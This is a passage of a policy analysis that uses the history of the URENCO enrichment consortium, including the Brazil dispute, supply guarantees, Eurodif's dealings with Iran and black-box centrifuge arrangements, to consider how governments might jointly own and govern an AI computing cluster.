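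Britain and West Germany accepted Brazil's existing safeguards, and the Dutch position gradually softened. CIA's *Brazil-Western Europe* reports that the Dutch foreign minister, Max van der Stoel, agreed in principle to safeguards only slightly stricter than those Brazil already had. The Dutch no longer believed they could use the fuel supply to stop Brazil from reprocessing. In December 1977 their government accepted a compromise on plutonium. Brazil would store it under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rules if such rules existed when the fuel was ready for reprocessing. Otherwise Brazil and the three URENCO governments would agree on special arrangements.

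The Dutch parliament rejected this. According to the CIA's *The National Intelligence Daily* (1978), parliament demanded firmer terms on plutonium by 1981. It also wanted any new URENCO customer to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities. At about the same time, parliament approved an expansion of the Almelo plant, partly to keep the Dutch share of URENCO's business and some influence over the partners' exports.

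The treaty required Dutch consent for any export of enriched uranium from the collaboration. But the CIA judged that the Netherlands had little leverage, because its partners were willing to supply Brazil without it and were likely to do so even if this destroyed the consortium. The partners also argued that the dispute was damaging URENCO's reputation with customers. *Memorandum, Foreign Minister Azeredo da Silveira, Information for the President of Brazil* (Azeredo da Silveira, February 1978) supports that claim. It records concern that URENCO was an unreliable supplier, mainly because of Dutch reluctance.

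In March the British energy secretary, Tony Benn, told parliament that there was "no need for a veto" (Hansard 1978). Talks with Brazil and the other partners were still going on in May. The Dutch parliament then narrowly approved the supply. Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch chronology of nuclear power, gives the parties in favour 81 of the 150 seats. Members of the governing Christian Democrats had criticised the deal for months, but the whole party voted for it under the threat of a cabinet crisis.

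The Netherlands won some concessions by resisting. The Tractatenblad's *Briefwisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1978) reproduces notes in which West Germany promised on 4 September to obtain Dutch agreement before it allowed Brazil to re-export uranium enriched in the Netherlands or nuclear material that Brazil produced from it. West Germany also had to seek Dutch agreement to any change in the level of physical protection. These terms fell well short of the original demand that Brazil join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the consent rule did not cover uranium enriched in Britain. URENCO had signed the supply contract by February 1980, according to Hansard (1980).

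### How Gronau got its plant

This dispute could easily explain why West Germany built an enrichment plant at Gronau, about 40 km from Almelo. Uranit, the German partner in URENCO, applied for the first permit in March 1978, at the height of the argument. A month earlier, the CIA had reported that West German businessmen were disappointed when the Dutch approved the Almelo expansion, because they had hoped for an excuse to push the Dutch out of URENCO and build at Gronau.

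WISE International traces the idea back to secret Joint Committee agreements of 1974 and 1977, which would have made a West German plant possible once URENCO's total capacity reached 2 million SWU a year. It also says the Dutch parliament approved Almelo's expansion in June 1978 on the assumption that this would prevent a plant in West Germany. The CIA dates the approval to about the beginning of February. The Dutch chronology may explain the difference, since it records that groundwork at Almelo began on 16 May, before a final decision.

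By February 1979 the three governments had agreed to expand Almelo to 600,000 SWU a year and Capenhurst to 400,000. Hansard (1979) records that they had also approved a centrifuge assembly plant at Gronau, with an enrichment plant to follow after further consultation. A year later URENCO's total capacity was only about 460,000 SWU, less than a quarter of the threshold in the earlier agreements. The dispute may therefore have brought the decision forward, though it did not create the plan. Enriching uranium in West Germany also gave the West German government some protection against future disagreements with the Dutch.

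Gronau began enriching uranium in 1985 with a capacity of 40,000 SWU a year. By 2023 its capacity had reached 3.7 million SWU a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO plans to expand the Gronau enrichment plant in Germany* (2023). The treaty required Dutch consent to the site, so the Netherlands could have vetoed it too. Its partners had been ready to proceed without the Netherlands over Brazil, which suggests why a refusal would have been risky.

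### The attempted sale

In 2013 all of URENCO's shareholders were preparing to sell. Britain wanted to reduce its national debt. E.ON and RWE had considered selling for over a decade, and Germany's 2011 decision to abandon nuclear power made them more determined to do so. The Dutch government had wanted to keep the existing structure, in which it and the British government together held a majority. But it feared being left with a third of the shares among private owners, so in May 2013 it agreed in principle to sell as well.

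Hibbs and Rengifo (2013) explain in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* that the Joint Committee had to approve any sale. The Dutch government set extensive conditions. It wanted the treaty governments to be able to approve new shareholders and the size of their holdings, remove shareholders' voting rights, and veto later sales. It also sought powers over enrichment contracts and the dismissal of directors. The other shareholders and potential buyers warned that these terms would make the shares unattractive.

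Hibbs and Rengifo thought a sale was unlikely to increase the risk of nuclear proliferation. Governments, not shareholders, controlled access to the technology, and the private German owners had never challenged that control. The Dutch government broadly agreed that treaties and laws were the main protection, but it still saw its shares as useful additional protection. Through its conditions for a sale, it tried to replace the influence it would lose by selling them.

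Negotiations took three years. By October 2016 the governments had agreed on Dutch legislation to protect the public interest, but E.ON and RWE rejected it on 13 October. They wanted to list their shares on a stock exchange, which the proposed law did not allow. The plan collapsed, and in 2020 the Dutch finance minister told the Tweede Kamer that a sale was no longer under consideration.

The Dutch government had enough power to shape the terms, but two companies without a seat on the Joint Committee rejected the deal. An AI consortium that planned to sell shares to private investors later, as Leicht proposes, could face the same problem. Governments would find it easier to write their approval rights into the shares at the start, before investors had paid for shares without them.

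### Which decisions should need everyone

In a jointly owned cluster, unanimity is best suited to decisions that would be hard to reverse and could harm members who opposed them. If daily operations also required it, one government could halt ordinary work.

| Decision | Nearest URENCO counterpart | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Admit a member or sell a share | Change in ownership | Unanimous |
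| Release model weights or send them outside the membership | Transfer of centrifuge know-how | Unanimous |
| Move chips to another country | Export of equipment or choice of a site | Unanimous |
| Buy the next generation of chips | Major investment | Large majority |
| Schedule jobs within agreed shares | Daily plant operation | Operator |
| Isolate a compromised system | Daily security work | Operator acts, members review |

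The case for a veto is strongest for releasing weights, because members could not recall copies once outsiders had them. A mistaken refusal would usually do less harm, since members could reconsider it later, though the delay could still be damaging if a competitor released a similar model in the meantime.

The operator needs standing authority to cut connections and suspend accounts without waiting for a vote. If an intruder is copying model weights, a committee that meets twice a year cannot respond in time, and even an emergency vote could take too long. Members could limit this authority by requiring the operator to report its actions to all of them immediately, and by requiring a vote to extend any suspension beyond a few days. Without a time limit, an operator influenced by one government could claim an emergency to shut out another member.

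Investment is the hardest case, because the cluster would regularly need new chips. If decisions had to be unanimous, one reluctant treasury could block purchases until the whole cluster was outdated. Majority voting could leave a government paying for a machine it had opposed. Members could let a dissenter opt out and accept a smaller share, but the equal ownership that URENCO is based on would gradually disappear.

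The dispute over Brazil also shows how supplying an ordinary customer can become a political question. Cluster members could reduce such conflicts by agreeing in advance on permitted customers and uses. The operator would then handle requests within those limits and refer only exceptions to the governments. URENCO handles contracts in a similar way, though cluster members would want better records of who approved each exception.

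The effectiveness of a veto also depends on the layout of the hardware. If each member has a site that can run the models by itself, a majority could use its own machines to serve a customer that another member had vetoed, much as Britain and West Germany might have supplied Brazil. If a training run needs every site, each member can enforce its veto, but an unrelated dispute can also interrupt the run.

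Exit would be harder to manage than at URENCO. A departing member could promise to keep the weights secret and obey limits on their use, similar to the continuing duties in Article XVII. But if it had a working copy of the model, it could keep using it without its former partners' machines. The founding agreement would have to specify whether a departing member keeps its copy, what happens to chips on its territory, and how much the others must pay for its share. URENCO's founders left the equivalent questions for later negotiations.

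### The effect of more members

Unanimous agreement becomes much harder to reach as membership grows. If each member independently approves 90% of proposals, the chance that all approve is 0.9³, or about 73%, with three members and 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, with ten. For ten members to agree as often as three, each would have to approve almost 97% of proposals.

Real governments do not vote independently. They often share interests, trade concessions and withdraw proposals that are certain to fail. If they always agreed with each other, 90% of proposals would pass however many members there were. The calculation therefore illustrates how adding members can make unanimity harder to reach, but it does not predict how often proposals would pass.

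Tan and colleagues name ten countries for their proposed consortium, more than three times URENCO's membership. Under the same assumptions, a rule requiring eight of ten votes would pass 93% of proposals. But up to two members would have to accept decisions they opposed, and governments are unlikely to tolerate that when the decision is about releasing dangerous weights. Leicht's initial group of the EU, Canada and Australia would have only three votes if the EU acted as one member. Much of the disagreement would remain within the EU, whose member states would first have to agree on a common position.

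### EuroHPC's alternative

EuroHPC already buys large computers jointly for Europe without giving every state a veto. The EU and more than thirty participating states fund its supercomputers. Under the 2021 regulation that re-established EuroHPC, the EU holds half the votes on its governing board. On general matters, the states divide the other half equally, and a decision needs 75% of all votes. The EU can therefore block such a decision alone, but no single state can. To pass one, the EU needs the support of at least half the states. Other formulas apply to research funding and to buying machines.

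EuroHPC also gives the EU access time on each supercomputer in proportion to its contribution to the machine's cost, and the states that paid the rest receive the remainder. This fits unequal national budgets more easily than URENCO's equal thirds. A member that pays more gets more access time, without necessarily getting more control over every decision.

EuroHPC's remit now includes AI gigafactories, which also bring in private investors. Under the July 2026 tender, public money would cover at most about a third of the cost. If members divided computing time strictly by contribution, public funders would get no more than that share. Governments that wanted a secure supply for hospitals or public agencies would have to reserve it by contract instead of relying on their share of the investment.

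EuroHPC's voting system suits decisions about purchases and research grants, where an outvoted state loses mainly money or computing time. URENCO's unanimity rule gives states more protection when a decision could spread a dangerous technology. A cluster could use both, with weighted votes on budgets and machines and a veto for each member on the release of model weights. The members would have to define carefully which decisions the veto covers, because a majority could otherwise describe a transfer of model weights as a routine service to a customer.

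## The promise to supply members

A vote on the Joint Committee lets a government block decisions, but it does not secure fuel for that country's reactors. The founding states relied on Article III(1) of the Treaty of Almelo to secure supply. The article requires the joint enterprises, now URENCO, to serve customers in those states. The UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) contains the text.

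### From best endeavours to a binding duty

Under Article III(1)(b), URENCO must use its "best endeavours" to meet every enrichment order from a customer in a member's territory, even if an order would require new capacity. This is only a duty to try, so URENCO could fail to deliver without breaking the treaty, for example if it could not raise the money for a new plant.

URENCO must meet the order if the customer's government, or companies in its territory, agree to pay whatever money is still missing for the new capacity. URENCO and the other governments can contribute, but they don't have to under the article. Suppose a Dutch utility's order required a €300 million extension. If URENCO offered €150 million and Britain and West Germany €50 million between them, URENCO would have to meet the order once the Dutch side agreed to pay the remaining €100 million. If nobody else contributed, the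 Dutch side would have to pay the full €300 million.

A member can therefore get capacity that its partners consider a bad investment, if it is willing to pay. But the article sets no price or delivery date, and it doesn't determine which member has priority when capacity is short or who owns an extension that one member financed. A partner that opposed an extension could not cancel the duty to supply, but it could veto the proposed sites in the Joint Committee.

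In return, Article III(1)(a) stops the founding states from taking part in commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the partnership, or helping anyone else to do so. A government planning new centrifuge research with a commercial aim must first offer the programme to the joint enterprise, and can go ahead alone only if the enterprise has not accepted within four months. It must also offer the results on fair terms before using them, and wait up to another four months. Governments that had given up the right to build their own centrifuge plants had good reason to want a claim on the joint ones. They could still buy enrichment elsewhere or develop another method, as West Germany did with the jet nozzle.

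The partners soon stopped sharing the cost of new capacity equally. According to *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert group's report published by the IAEA, they had planned to invest equal amounts in every plant. By the mid-1970s they disagreed about when to build and how to sell, and adopted a formula under which the host country's partner paid two-thirds. They later raised the host's share to 90%, before bringing all the plants under single ownership. For much of URENCO's early history, a country that wanted more capacity at home therefore paid for most of it. This resembles the bargain in Article III(1)(b), although the group does not report that any government formally invoked it.

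### A guarantee of centrifuges

By 2005 the enrichment companies needed a supply guarantee of their own, because URENCO and its competitor Areva (now Orano) would both depend on the same centrifuge maker, ETC. Areva was buying half of ETC so that it could replace an ageing diffusion plant.

The founding states and France addressed centrifuge supply in the Treaty of Cardiff, signed on 12 July 2005 and reproduced in the UK government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007). Under Article II(6), nothing in the treaty may hinder URENCO's and Areva's right to receive centrifuges from ETC "in such quantities as they certify is necessary" for their enrichment operations, so the buyers decide how many they need. Under Article II(7), the governments must ensure that ETC does not discriminate between customers or plants in the four countries.

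Article II(6) of the Treaty of Cardiff protects the enrichment companies' entitlement to supplies from ETC but doesn't create it, so they still need supply agreements with ETC. The clause seems designed to stop the four governments, which supervise ETC by unanimous vote, from using their powers to ration either company. It helps the enrichment companies obtain centrifuges, whereas the clause in the Treaty of Almelo can benefit an electricity company that needs enriched uranium.

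An AI consortium would need guarantees at both levels, because its members would depend on the operator for computing time and the operator would depend on a manufacturer for chips. The chip guarantee would be harder to get, because the consortium would be buying from an American company it didn't own, whereas ETC belongs to the two companies it supplies.

### Promise, ownership and possession

A member's access to the product can rest on a legal promise, a share of ownership or physical possession of the site. A promise gives the member a claim to deliveries, but someone has to enforce it. A share usually brings votes and profits, but it includes a right to the product only if the owners have agreed to that. Whoever possesses the site can run the machines, even without a legal right to do so.

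West Germany initially had a share in URENCO and a promise of supply, but no enrichment plant at home. The IAEA group says the first German-owned capacity was in a joint Dutch-German plant in the Netherlands. Until the Gronau plant opened, West German customers relied on plants in other countries.

A recent dispute in Niger shows that an ownership share and a favourable ruling can achieve little without physical control. Orano owned 63.4% of SOMAÏR, a uranium mining company there, and a state company owned the rest. In World Nuclear News' *Nigerien authorities in control of SOMAÏR operations*, Orano said that SOMAÏR was no longer carrying out its board's decisions and that the authorities had taken operational control. Orano won an arbitration decision in September 2025, but two months later a shipment of uranium left the mine. Orano called this a breach of the decision and said it had no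 official information about the quantity or destination.

### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Eurodif, the French-led enrichment consortium, relied on one plant in one country. According to Genton's report to the French Senate, *Convention intergouvernementale relative à la société Eurodif* (1980), the URENCO countries joined the early talks but left because they preferred centrifuges to French diffusion technology. France went ahead with Italy, Spain and Belgium. Each partner could take enriched uranium in proportion to its share of the capital.

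The partners argued over where to build. Italy offered better tax terms than France, but France secured the plant for Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, by using all the influence of its Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which owned the technology. Genton told his fellow senators that a French site removed the political risks of relying on a plant abroad. The other partners had to accept such risks.

Iran joined Eurodif in 1975. According to the French Court of Cassation's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), it agreed to lend the CEA $1 billion, and the French state guaranteed repayment. It also acquired a right to 10% of the enriched uranium and an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, through its 40% share of Sofidif, a Franco-Iranian company that owned 25% of Eurodif. At the plant's planned capacity of 10.8 million SWU a year, Iran's allocation would have been about 1.08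 million SWU, enough for seven or eight 1,000-megawatt reactors. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports that Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

The government that took power after the 1979 revolution did not want the nuclear programme. Iran had already stopped making payments and had stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed. In June 1979 it announced that it would not take the enriched uranium, which was due to start arriving in January 1981. Eurodif put its losses at nearly 9 billion francs and began arbitration. In October 1979 it also got a French court to freeze the money that France owed Iran on the loan.

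Iran argued that the money it had lent to help build the plant was immune from the freeze because it belonged to a foreign state. A Paris appeal court agreed in 1982, but the French Court of Cassation overturned that ruling and, in March 1989, upheld the freeze because the loan had financed a commercial project. The loan thus served as security for Eurodif's claims against Iran, while the arbitrators were left to decide how much either side owed the other.

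France and Iran were also negotiating a political settlement. Iran's state news agency reported a first repayment of $330 million from France, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). By September 1989 France had repaid $630 million, according to MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989). Under the settlement at the end of 1991, repayments to Iran came to $1.6 billion including interest, and French companies also received compensation, according to Arms Control Today. Eurodif never delivered fuel to Iran.

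The Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* cites French newspaper reports that Iran asked for enriched uranium after all, at the last moment in July 1991, and that Paris refused. Iran had no working nuclear power station at the time, and France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Iran's Position within EURODIF*, the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Iran kept its stake in Sofidif, whose role was to sit on Eurodif's supervisory board and pass on dividends. UN sanctions later froze the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation, which held the stake.

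Iran alleged a series of broken promises in *Communication datée du 1er mars 2010 reçue du Représentant permanent* (2010), a note circulated by the IAEA. It complained that it had received no enrichment at all, despite owning 10% of Eurodif and lending $1 billion. It also accused the United States, West Germany and France of withholding other nuclear material, including 50 tonnes of uranium that it said was still in France despite a court decision in Lausanne. The note does not mention that Iran had cancelled its Eurodif purchases in 1979.

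Eurodif delivered nothing in the early 1980s because of the cancellation, so the case does not show a host cutting off a partner that was meeting its obligations. Iran's complaint is stronger for 1991, when it still had a stake and France would not let it resume purchases. Iran could not turn its shares into fuel without a current contract or a plant of its own. The IAEA group, however, judged that Eurodif had given its European partners "irrevocable security of supply". A host can supply its partners reliably for decades while relations are good, but members most need a guarantee when relations are poor.

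Italy, by contrast, was entitled to more enrichment than it could use. Its reactor programme fell behind, but it still had to take and pay for its allocation. It eventually negotiated its share down from 25% to 16.25%, according to Genton. A guaranteed allocation can become a burden if a member must pay for it regardless of need.

### Plants in all three founding states

URENCO is not known to have refused to supply a customer in a founding state. The IAEA group describes disputes among the partners over technology and investment, but does not mention a member that went without fuel. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the promise has rarely been seriously tested. When the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders in 1974, URENCO had little capacity. By the time of the group's report, world capacity was about 50 million SWU a year and demand about 38 million, so a customer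 that URENCO refused could probably have bought elsewhere. URENCO's contracts are also confidential, so a dispute might never have become public.

URENCO has plants in all three founding countries, so each government physically controls some of the capacity. If the Dutch government kept all of Almelo's output, about 70% of the company's capacity would remain elsewhere. No founding state can completely cut off the other two, whereas France could have cut off its Eurodif partners.

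A host that took over its plant would also struggle to expand it. The IAEA group noted in 2005 that existing plants could keep running if a country withdrew, but that URENCO had concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacturing in the Netherlands and research in Germany. A country acting alone would have had to rebuild the skills it lacked. This division of work made a takeover less attractive, but it also made each member more dependent on the others.

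The same group considered turning existing national plants into international ones, and thought customers would probably need several plants in "sufficiently politically diverse countries" to feel secure. URENCO's three European host countries are close allies. Having a plant in each protects members well if they quarrel with one host, but gives less protection to a customer outside the partnership if all the governments agree to refuse it.

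### A supply clause for computing time

An AI consortium could adapt Article III(1)(b) by guaranteeing each member a number of chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip used for one hour). The operator would have to try to meet requests for more, and to expand the cluster if the requesting member covered the funding shortfall.

A supply clause would have to specify the type of chip and how many chips a member could use at once. An allotment of 720,000 chip-hours could mean 30,000 chips for a day or 1,000 chips for 30 days. A large training run needs many connected chips at the same time, while a hospital service might need a small number continuously. A separative work unit is simpler to promise because it represents the same amount of enrichment whenever the plant does the work. Unused chip-hours also can't be stored for later, as enriched uranium can.

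The operator could keep spare chips for emergencies, but members would have to pay for machines that usually stood idle. It would be cheaper to let members lend or sell the hours they didn't need, as long as they could reclaim them at short notice. This would also help a member in Italy's position, with more capacity than it could use.

Members could also fill some gaps in the Almelo clause. They could agree that whoever pays for an extension gets the extra chip-hours, and set a deadline for installing the chips. If they approved several sites with spare electricity at the start, no government could later block a paid-for extension by objecting to its location.

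However, the operator could install only the chips it was able to buy. The US government could promise to license every chip that the consortium certified it needed. This would combine the Cardiff rule on quantities with an idea from nuclear fuel policy. Yudin (2010), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, lists a British proposal for supplier governments to assure enrichment services by guaranteeing export licences. He also reports that many states without enrichment industries distrusted such schemes. In June 2009 some of them blocked an attempt to advance two fuel-bank proposals on the IAEA's board. Customers who lost access to American models within hours in June 2026 might similarly doubt a promise of chips.

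The consortium would also have to decide whether to copy the ban on outside activity. Members with their own AI companies and national computing centres would probably refuse to give them up. Keeping them would give these members another source of compute if the consortium fell short, but they might also put their money and best staff into national projects first. A consortium that did forbid rival frontier clusters should make its members a stronger promise than Almelo's, with fixed delivery dates and a rule for sharing scarce capacity.

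A broken promise would need a quick remedy. Iran eventually got its loan back with interest, but a refund years later would not help a government that had lost computing time during an emergency. The agreement could require the other sites to make up a member's missing hours automatically while arbitrators considered the dispute. It could also bar the host from using its own courts to freeze members' contributions.

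### If a host seizes its site

The IAEA group called it "breakout" when a host expels international staff and operates a shared facility without outside control. To see how the number of sites affects this risk, suppose three equal members own 90,000 identical chips and each can use 30,000. One host then seizes the chips on its territory, and the other two members split the rest equally.

| Number of equal sites | Chips under the seizing host's control | Chips left for the other two | Chips for each of them |
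|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 45,000 | 45,000 | 22,500 |
| Three | 30,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |

If a host seizes one of three sites, the other members keep two-thirds of the capacity, and each still has as many chips as before. The host escapes the consortium's rules but gains no chips, because it was already entitled to a third of them. If there is only one site, the host triples its computing capacity and the other members lose all of theirs. Having several sites therefore reduces both the damage from a seizure and the reward for attempting one.

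The protection is weaker if members outnumber sites. With ten equal members and three sites, each member starts with 9,000 chips. A host that seizes its site gets 30,000, while the other nine members are left with about 6,700 each. Seven of those nine have no chips on their territory and must trust the two remaining hosts.

The remaining sites also have to be able to run without the seized one. If all three were training one model together, the other two could at best continue from the last saved copy, and the rest of the run would take about one and a half times as long. They would need their own staff and control software, and a copy of the weights stored outside the seized site. Keeping a copy at every site would meet that last need, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the weights. If one country hosted the system that managed access to all the chips, its government could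 stop the entire cluster without taking over the other sites.

### Why a fixed allotment loses value

A member could receive every chip-hour it was promised and still fall far behind the leading developers. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of leading AI clusters grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. If that rate continued, a cluster that began level with the leader and never changed would have 40% of the leader's performance after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three.

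The growth rate could change, but the allotment would still shrink quickly relative to leading clusters. If leading clusters only doubled in performance each year, the unchanged cluster would have 12.5% of their performance after three years. If they tripled, it would have less than 4%.

The loss would matter most to members that had joined to train frontier models. A hospital could keep using a model that met its needs, and more efficient models might let it do more with the same number of chip-hours.

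Enrichment plants age much more slowly than compute clusters. Eurodif's Tricastin plant ran for more than three decades, although centrifuges eventually made its technology uncompetitive. The IAEA group pointed out that when the plant needed replacing, France's partners could take part in the broad decision but had no access to detailed technical assessments and had to rely on France's confidential judgement. Members of a cluster would face similar decisions far more often. If one government or company controlled the technical information, the others could not judge whether an expensive upgrade was necessary.

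Promising a member a percentage of the cluster, such as a third, would not solve the problem either, because the whole cluster could become outdated. To keep pace with a leader growing 2.5-fold a year, a member that began with 30,000 chips would need the equivalent of 75,000 of them after one year and about 470,000 after three. It would need fewer chips if they were newer, but the bill would still rise steeply. Under a clause modelled on Almelo's, a member could insist on expansion if its partners lost interest, but it might have to pay the whole cost itself.

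## Sharing output or machines without sharing know-how

A member of a joint project can have a secure supply without learning how the technology works. URENCO and its governments have shared the gas centrifuge in three ways, which differ in how much the recipient learns. The founding states pooled their know-how for designing and building centrifuges. France and the United States received working centrifuges without the design, an arrangement called black-box supply. Ordinary customers receive only enriched uranium.

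| Arrangement | Recipients | What they get | What the supplier keeps | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled know-how | Britain, the Netherlands, West Germany | Designs, research results and the right to use them | Ownership of older inventions | Shared model weights and training methods |
| Black-box supply | France, the United States | Working centrifuges and the knowledge to run a plant | Centrifuge design and manufacture | Encrypted weights on chips at a member's site |
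| Output alone | Electricity companies | Enriched uranium | Machines and know-how | Answers through an interface |

### What the founders pooled

URENCO's founders agreed to share centrifuge technology with one another, though people who know the company for its black boxes sometimes assume otherwise. Article I(4) of the Treaty of Almelo required a joint research programme. Annex I, which the UK government published with the treaty, set the terms for sharing patents, designs, copyrights and know-how.

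Each state kept the rights it already held, but it had to do everything in its power to give the joint enterprise a free licence to use them, subject to any earlier commitments. The enterprise could also pass these rights on to others working on the project.

Free licences alone would have favoured the partner with the least to contribute, so the annex added a payment for past work. An Evaluation Group, with one member from each state, was to hear evidence from the owners of the older inventions. It would compare how much each country's inventions had contributed to the first joint plant design, and set a royalty as a percentage of the value of plants built to that design. The Joint Committee would add up the value of the plants committed over a period it chose, and tell the enterprise what to pay each state.

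If the group had set a royalty of 2% and the enterprise had committed itself to plants worth £200 million, the enterprise would have owed £4 million. If the group had also attributed half of the useful older know-how to Britain, 30% to the Netherlands and 20% to West Germany, they would have received £2 million, £1.2 million and £0.8 million. Their interests in the enterprise would have remained equal.

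New inventions from the joint programme belonged to the enterprise. The organisation that made an invention could apply for the patent, but had to hand over the rights within six months. The enterprise then licensed the invention free of charge for work within the collaboration. Other companies in the three countries could license it on commercial terms for uses other than centrifuge enrichment.

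The secrecy rules in Annex II also show that the founders expected to exchange sensitive material. The rules provided for sending classified documents and equipment between the three countries, and for visits by cleared staff to restricted areas in a partner's plants. Visitors needed written accreditation from their own government, which stated how long it was valid and the highest classification of material they could see. Pooling therefore gave the partners access to each other's work without giving every employee access to every design.

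In practice, the founders shared knowledge before they merged their machines. The early plants used different national designs, with British centrifuges at Capenhurst and Dutch and German ones at Almelo. The annex had let national programmes continue until joint research began. Even so, German designs reached the Netherlands early enough for A.Q. Khan to obtain them while working there.

### Centrifuges for France

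France never developed its own centrifuge industry. Areva (now Orano) ran an old diffusion plant at Tricastin that used the output of three of the four reactors next to it. Pintat (2005) told the French Senate in *Rapport sur le projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord* that electricity made up about 60% of the cost of enrichment by diffusion. Areva considered lasers as a replacement, but independent experts concluded in 2000 that they would not be competitive in time, so Areva turned to URENCO.

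Areva and URENCO signed contracts in November 2003, but the Treaty of Almelo required an agreement between governments before France could receive the technology. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord* (2005), the contracts would lapse if the agreement was not in force by the end of 2005. That agreement, the Treaty of Cardiff, did not enter into force until 1 July 2006, so the companies evidently kept the deal in place past the deadline.

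Areva bought half of ETC, but ETC remained the sole owner of the technology. Areva's enrichment business received a licence to use it and agreed to pay a royalty based on the capacity of the machines delivered. Pintat stressed that the licence did not transfer the technology, but ETC still had to provide the information and know-how needed to design, build and run the new plant.

Areva's staff had to understand how the cascades behaved to run them, but they did not need to know how to manufacture a rotor. Sortir du nucléaire, a French anti-nuclear network, described the arrangement as a "boîte noire" (black box) that Areva would pay dearly to use without gaining access to the technology. That description is broadly right about the centrifuge, but it understates how much Areva would know about the plant.

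Article VII(2) of the Treaty of Cardiff requires the four governments to ensure that nobody gains access to classified information merely by owning shares in ETC (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology*, 2007). This applies to URENCO's half of the shares as well as Areva's. Classified information includes anything the centrifuges' parts would reveal, so the secrecy rules also cover what an operator might learn by taking one apart.

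Access to the more sensitive material depends on a person's clearance and need to know. Citizens of the four countries are eligible, while others need the unanimous consent of the committee that supervises ETC. A cleared French engineer at ETC could therefore work on designs that Areva's directors had no right to see. The French government has a vote on the committee, so it can veto exports of technology that the French operator does not fully know.

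The treaty also makes it hard for an operator to use its experience to develop a rival machine. The governments must help ETC obtain any centrifuge technology that emerges from plants using its machines. If Areva or URENCO wants to start commercial centrifuge research elsewhere, it must first offer the project to ETC.

At Tricastin, ETC supplied centrifuges made in Germany and the Netherlands, and workers assembled them on site. AREVA's *Enrichment* (2009) lists the plant's operator SET, the lead contractor SGN and the supplier ETC as present when the first cascade began turning that December. Contracts between the companies cover ETC's services during construction and operation. The treaty does not assign installation or repairs to a particular company, but its secrecy rules limit who may work on the inside of a centrifuge.

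The plant, Georges Besse II, cost €4 billion and has run at full capacity since the end of 2016, according to Orano's *Managing the facilities life cycle*. Orano is now adding four modules identical to the existing ones, which will raise capacity by about 30%. They will enter service between 2028 and 2030, according to *Georges Besse II, la Tour Eiffel de l'uranium se métamorphose* (Hurlin, 2025). Two decades after the treaty, France apparently still depends on ETC for the centrifuges.

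### The plant in New Mexico

In the early 1990s URENCO and several American electricity companies formed Louisiana Energy Services to build a centrifuge plant in the United States. NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing* records that the partnership applied in January 1991 to build in Homer, Louisiana. It withdrew the application in 1998 and received a licence in June 2006 for a different site in Eunice, New Mexico. According to *Louisiana Energy Services (LES) Gas Centrifuge Facility*, the American partners left after the licence was issued, and URENCO became the sole owner.

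At Eunice, unlike at Tricastin, the group that developed the technology also owns the plant. The host country, the United States, is outside that group, but Urenco USA says an American workforce operates the plant under NRC supervision.

The legal basis is the Washington Agreement, which the three founding governments and the United States signed on 24 July 1992. It entered into force on 1 February 1995, according to Verdragenbank's *Agreement regarding the establishment, construction and operation of a Uranium Enrichment installation*, the Dutch government's treaty record. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (1994) allows centrifuge technology to enter the United States to build and operate this plant. The technology may leave only for another party to the agreement.

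The host government has some access to the technology. Classified information sent to the United States goes first to the NRC, which also receives the information it needs for licensing. The American government may not use what it learns for other purposes without the written consent of the other three governments. It must protect the information at least as strictly as they do, and may give access only to people authorised by one of the responsible national agencies.

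The agreement also covers secrets passing from the United States to Europe. Once the plant is running, its operating data may count as Restricted Data, a category of nuclear secrets under American law. URENCO and the European governments then need a special procedure to see that data, even though Europeans designed the machines.

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012) describes such a procedure in detail. The United States and the four ETC governments signed it in Paris in 2011. It covers American plants, other than the one at Eunice, that URENCO or Areva might build with ETC's centrifuges. Areva never built its planned American plant, but the procedure shows how closely governments were prepared to control information from a black box.

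The Europeans had to supply a guide to the data they expected, including normal and extreme operating values, likely malfunctions and how failed centrifuges would appear in the data. An American citizen approved by the NRC would compare the plant's data with this guide before any of it went to Europeans. Unexpected results would go to the American government, which, without revealing the data, would ask the Europeans to show that they already knew of such results. If they could not, it would withhold the results. The NRC would also periodically audit a sample.

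The agreement acknowledged a gap in these controls, because technicians from ETC, URENCO or Areva supporting the plant on site could see data before anyone had screened it. An operator that needs a supplier's specialists cannot easily keep the machine's behaviour secret from them.

### If the host keeps the machines

Black-box supply lets a country enrich uranium without giving it the means to build more centrifuges. The host would have to return to the supplier to double its capacity, and it could not easily equip a secret second plant. Foreign staff at the declared plant would also have a good chance of noticing if someone began to rearrange the cascades.

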